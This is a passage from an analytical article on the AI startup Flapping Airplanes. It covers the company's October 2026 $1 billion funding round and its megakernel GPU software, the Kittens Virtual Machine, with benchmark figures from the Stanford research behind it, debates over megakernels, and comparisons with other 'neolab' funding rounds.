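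Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A model that misreads an image at the start has little to gain from more reasoning, so the labs probably need better ways of learning from images. That is closer to what GV was asking for than more reasoning training would be.

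## The October 2026 funding round and the work on chip software

On 21 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, Flapping Airplanes announced that it had raised $1 billion in a Series A, a startup's second main sale of shares. The company was not yet selling anything. It named Index Ventures and Lux Capital as co-leads of the round. Bloomberg reported a $6 billion valuation and also listed Sequoia, GV and Kleiner Perkins as investors, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026). Stanciuc writes that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, is also an investor.

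The valuation had quadrupled since January, but the share price probably rose somewhat less. If both valuations include the new money, the company was worth $1.5 billion just after the seed round and $5 billion just before the October round, so each share became worth about 3.3 times as much. The seed investors' 12 percent stake, bought for $180 million, would have shrunk to 10 percent and be worth $600 million.

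GV, which says it co-led the seed round, took part in this round but did not lead it. Index, whose role in the seed round is less clear, had raised $2 billion in August to back more AI companies. GV does not seem to have published a follow-up to its January essay.

In January the founders had talked mostly about how models learn, but in October they also talked at length about chips. Aidan Smith told Bloomberg that the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. This is an odd first project for a company set up to find new ways of learning, but the way GPUs waste time helps explain it.

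### Why chips stand idle

A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel, 148 of them on Nvidia's B200. Programmers give it work as kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A language model runs about a hundred kernels in sequence to produce a single token.

Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, measured the cost of working this way while Ben Spector was still at Stanford. They used a small Meta model, Llama-1B, which was answering one user on one H100, an older Nvidia chip. For every token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from its main memory. They take up 2.48 gigabytes, and the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second:

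3.35 × 10¹² / 2.48 × 10⁹ ≈ 1,350 tokens per second

That is the physical limit. Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of the chip's reading speed. The team found three causes:

- A kernel can't start until every part of the previous one has finished. If a kernel has 512 equal pieces of work and the chip has 148 processors, the last round occupies only 68 of them and leaves 80 idle.
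- Launching a kernel takes about 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 with a shortcut that Nvidia provides.
- Each new kernel has to fetch its parameters from memory before it can calculate anything.

These delays are tiny, but Llama-1B has 16 layers with about seven kernels each. Suppose each kernel wastes 5 microseconds:

- reading the parameters: 1 second / 1,350 ≈ 740 microseconds
- waiting: 16 × 7 × 5 = 560 microseconds
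- total: 1,300 microseconds per token, or about 770 tokens per second

### One program instead of a hundred

Spector's team replaced the hundred kernels with one, which they called a megakernel. It contains an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out. Each processor on the chip gets a list of instructions and works through it without stopping. Because the next instruction is already on the list, the interpreter can start loading its parameters while the current instruction is still finishing.

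One advantage of separate kernels is that each waits for the previous one to finish, so a programmer knows that its inputs are ready. The megakernel needs another way to guarantee this, so the team set up counters in the chip's memory. An instruction adds one to a counter when it finishes, and an instruction that needs its result waits until the counter reaches the right value, without having to wait for unrelated work.

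Flapping Airplanes' system, the Kittens Virtual Machine, also uses one long-running program that stays on the chip and takes instructions. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a computer with its own instruction set. According to EconoTimes, the founders say one program can coordinate training, inference and other computing work across many GPUs.

The name comes from ThunderKittens, a library that Ben Spector and his Stanford colleagues wrote so that fast GPU programs could be short. Its code page includes a 58-line program for attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. The program reached 74 percent of the theoretical top speed of an RTX 4090, a chip sold mainly for video games. In March 2025, *ThunderMLA* (Spector, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) combined the parts of a more complicated attention step into one kernel, a forerunner of the interpreter.

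### The measured speeds

The whole-model megakernels followed in May and September 2025. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) moved from the 1-billion-parameter model to Llama-70B, which was split across eight H100s and run on 65,536 prompts.

| Date | Task | Chip | Speed compared with existing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attention only, while generating text | Not given here | 20–35% faster than DeepSeek's FlashMLA |
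| May 2025 | Llama-1B, one user | H100 | Over 1.5 times SGLang, almost 2.5 times vLLM |
| May 2025 | Llama-1B, one user | B200 | Over 1.5 times SGLang, over 3.5 times vLLM |
| September 2025 | Llama-70B, many users | Eight H100s | 22% faster than SGLang |

The gain was much smaller for the large model. Its operations take longer, so the gaps between them matter less, and the team had to save time in other ways. A GPU has separate hardware for arithmetic, for reading memory and for exchanging data with other GPUs, and ordinary software tends to use these one at a time. The megakernel used them at the same time. It also let each processor take its next job from a shared queue, so a slow processor didn't hold up the rest. In a test that had the model tell short jokes about cookies, removing the queue cut the speed by 14 percent with 8,192 requests in a batch. With 1,024, the model ran slightly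 faster without the queue.

Most companies that run chatbots serve many users at once, so the 22 percent figure is a better guide to the commercial value than the larger ones. The team warned that this was research code it did not intend to support.

All the speeds in the table are for running trained models. In September 2025 Spector and colleagues hoped that a more general set of instructions "might make megakernels for training viable", and the Kittens Virtual Machine looks like an attempt to build such a set. But the company seems to have published no benchmark for it. Its claim that a single program handles training and inference well therefore rests on the founders' statements and older results for a narrower task.

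Better evidence that megakernels can speed up training comes from another company, Cursor. In August 2026 it released Mixture of Kittens, a megakernel for training models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Stuart Sul, one of Spector's coauthors on the Llama work, led the team, and Cursor reported a 41 percent increase in overall tokens per second, according to Latent Space's *Megakernels are so dead and so back*. Cursor gives the code away, so Flapping Airplanes may have trouble charging for a training megakernel.

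### Doubts about megakernels

The same article reports an argument among engineers about whether megakernels have a future. One said that companies that build megakernels very often don't use them in their products. Separate kernels can be faster because engineers can optimize each one, while a megakernel is very hard to write well. The engineer added that when a model is split across several GPUs, they still have to exchange partial results even if the kernels are combined. That is true, though the Llama-70B megakernel was designed to do other work during the exchange.

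Nvidia may also remove some of the waste itself. On its new Rubin chips, a kernel can start part of its work as processors become free, without waiting for the slowest part of the previous kernel to finish. This would reduce the first of the three delays that Spector's team found. Any startup that sells a remedy for a weakness in Nvidia's chips runs the risk that Nvidia will fix it, even with Nvidia as an investor.

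Other companies use the idea. In September, Cohere (2026), which develops language models for businesses, described what it believes is the first complete serving system built around a megakernel. It credited *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* as the pioneering work. For the model Cohere tested, vLLM reached 185 of a possible 470 tokens per second on an H100. Together AI, a cloud company that supported the Stanford research, lists a customer using megakernels in production, though only on a slide in a sales presentation.

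Cohere's figures also give a ceiling for this kind of work. Perfect software would make that model about 2.5 times faster:

470 / 185 ≈ 2.5

The ceiling varies between models, but better use of the same chip can't come close to the thousandfold gain in data efficiency that Asher Spector has named as a target.

### How chip software could help with new ways of learning

The company still has a good reason to write such software. Suppose launching a kernel and waiting for its data wastes 5 microseconds. The chip is then busy 95 percent of the time for a large multiplication that takes 100 microseconds, but only 17 percent for an operation that takes 1 microsecond.

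Current transformers consist mostly of large multiplications, so they suit the standard software. A replacement for gradient descent might need many small, irregular updates, with parts of the network changing at different times. It could run so slowly on standard software that researchers might drop it before finding out whether it learned more from each example. An interpreter that moves from one small instruction to the next with little delay would let them test such a method more fairly.

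The argument has limits because someone still has to write efficient instructions for each new operation, and GPUs are built to be far better at large multiplications than at anything else. The company has not published an example of a learning method that its software made practical.

Cheaper computing could also help with data efficiency more directly, because methods such as ensembling use extra computing to learn more from the same data. The founders had planned to spend most of the seed money on compute, as TBPN Digest reported, so they had good reason to get more computing out of their chips.

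### The case in January and the case in October

In January, Cahn wrote that data, "not compute", was the bottleneck to further scaling. In October, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply" and that getting 10 percent more performance out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable", Stanciuc reports.

Index Ventures' emphasis moved the same way. Its January post based the case for investing on the belief that models could be orders of magnitude more data-efficient, and did not mention chips. Shardul Shah and Mark Xu, who wrote that post, called their October one "Toward More Efficient AI", and "efficient" can cover both data and chips. According to EconoTimes's summary, Index sees the company as an effort to make AI computing more efficient.

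Spector is right about the money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion. If every chip did 10 percent more work, OpenAI could do the same computing for about $45.5 billion, saving more than four times the amount of the Series A.

But the same 10 percent would hardly make a model more capable. By OpenAI's scaling law from 2020, it would multiply pretraining loss by

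1.1^−0.050 ≈ 0.995

which is a reduction of about half a percent. GV wrote that breakthroughs don't come from "optimizing the status quo", and a 10 percent gain per chip on today's models is about as pure an example of such optimization as one could find.

The company says it is working on both shortages. Spector told Bloomberg that it wants to train models with less data and computing power, and to get more out of the chips that run them. This fits a generous reading of GV's essay, because GV objected to the belief that compute is enough and never said that a good research company would need little of it. It is harder to reconcile with GV's promise of "a different approach altogether". If the chip software turns out to be mainly a tool for testing new learning methods, the company is still doing what GV paid for. If the software becomes the product, GV will have backed a company that makes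 other people's clusters more productive.

So far, more of the chip work is public than of the research on data efficiency. By early December 2026, Flapping Airplanes seemed to have published no paper or benchmark on data efficiency. That is weak evidence against its research, since the company is about a year old and Cahn allowed 5 to 10 years for such projects. It may also want to keep a good method secret. Still, Magic published its pretraining results after spending a few million dollars, and university groups have published data-efficiency gains with far less money than Flapping Airplanes has. The investors who paid four times the January valuation may have seen private results, or they may have been paying the going rate for such a team.

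### Selling the technology

In January, the founders had postponed taking on customers. Spector now says the company plans to sell its technology eventually, so other companies can run AI more cheaply. He gave no date or price, and didn't say whether customers would buy software, a service or a license.

GV complained that scale orthodoxy was turning startups into "licensing vehicles". The phrase could mean companies that rent a larger company's model, or the shells left behind by license-and-hire deals. The plan doesn't fit either meaning very well, because the company would sell its own invention and could keep its staff and continue its research. Selling tools to many customers is an ordinary business that GV could welcome without contradicting itself.

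The customers are more awkward for GV. A 10 percent gain is worth most to whoever owns the most chips, which means the large labs and the cloud companies that supply them. If they buy the software, Flapping Airplanes will earn its money by making scale cheaper. The largest customers would also have the strongest reason to want the engineers. Nvidia got both technology and engineers from the chip designer Groq in 2025. Flapping Airplanes now works on a related problem, and Nvidia already owns part of the company. With $1 billion in the bank, Flapping Airplanes can afford to refuse an offer for its software and engineers for at least some years. It could not have been as sure of that after the seed round.

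### Other neolabs and the size of the bet

By October, many investors had made investments similar to the one GV called "anti-consensus". The table lists money that neolabs raised or reportedly sought in 2026.

| Company | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | Raised in January and October |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Announced in April |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | Raised in March |
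| Mirendil | $200 million | Raised in June |
| Core Automation | Up to $1 billion | Reportedly seeking early in the year |
| Flourish | About $500 million | Reportedly seeking in May |

Investors who wanted to bet on a different approach to AI had several companies to choose from. One was AMI Labs, the company of Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. Another was Flourish, led by Internet Explorer co-creator Thomas Reardon, which aims to build brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. According to The Decoder, Core Automation shares Flapping Airplanes' interest in data efficiency.

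David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience. According to AI Tech Connect, Sequoia co-led its funding round, and Index, Nvidia and Google took part. If that list is correct, three of Flapping Airplanes' investors also backed a rival idea about what should replace current methods. Google, whose AI lab seems to be one of those GV had in mind, also invested in a company that the trade press calls "anti-LLM", meaning opposed to large language models. That is hard to reconcile with a dogma of scale, though a parent company's investment is weak evidence of what its researchers believe.

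Ineffable also needs a lot of hardware. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google's cloud to supply it with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Ineffable has rejected language models but still has to compete for chips, and Asher Spector evidently expects that his own company will have to as well.

The bet was still unusual, judging by the amount of money behind it. The completed rounds in the table come to about $3.5 billion, roughly half a percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. Anthropic raised almost 19 times as much in its May round alone. Among venture investors, though, paying a billion dollars for a research team without a product had become fairly normal by the time Index and Lux did it. Index Ventures calls the three founders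 "cheerful contrarians" on its website, but by then some of the best-known investors in the industry were backing them.
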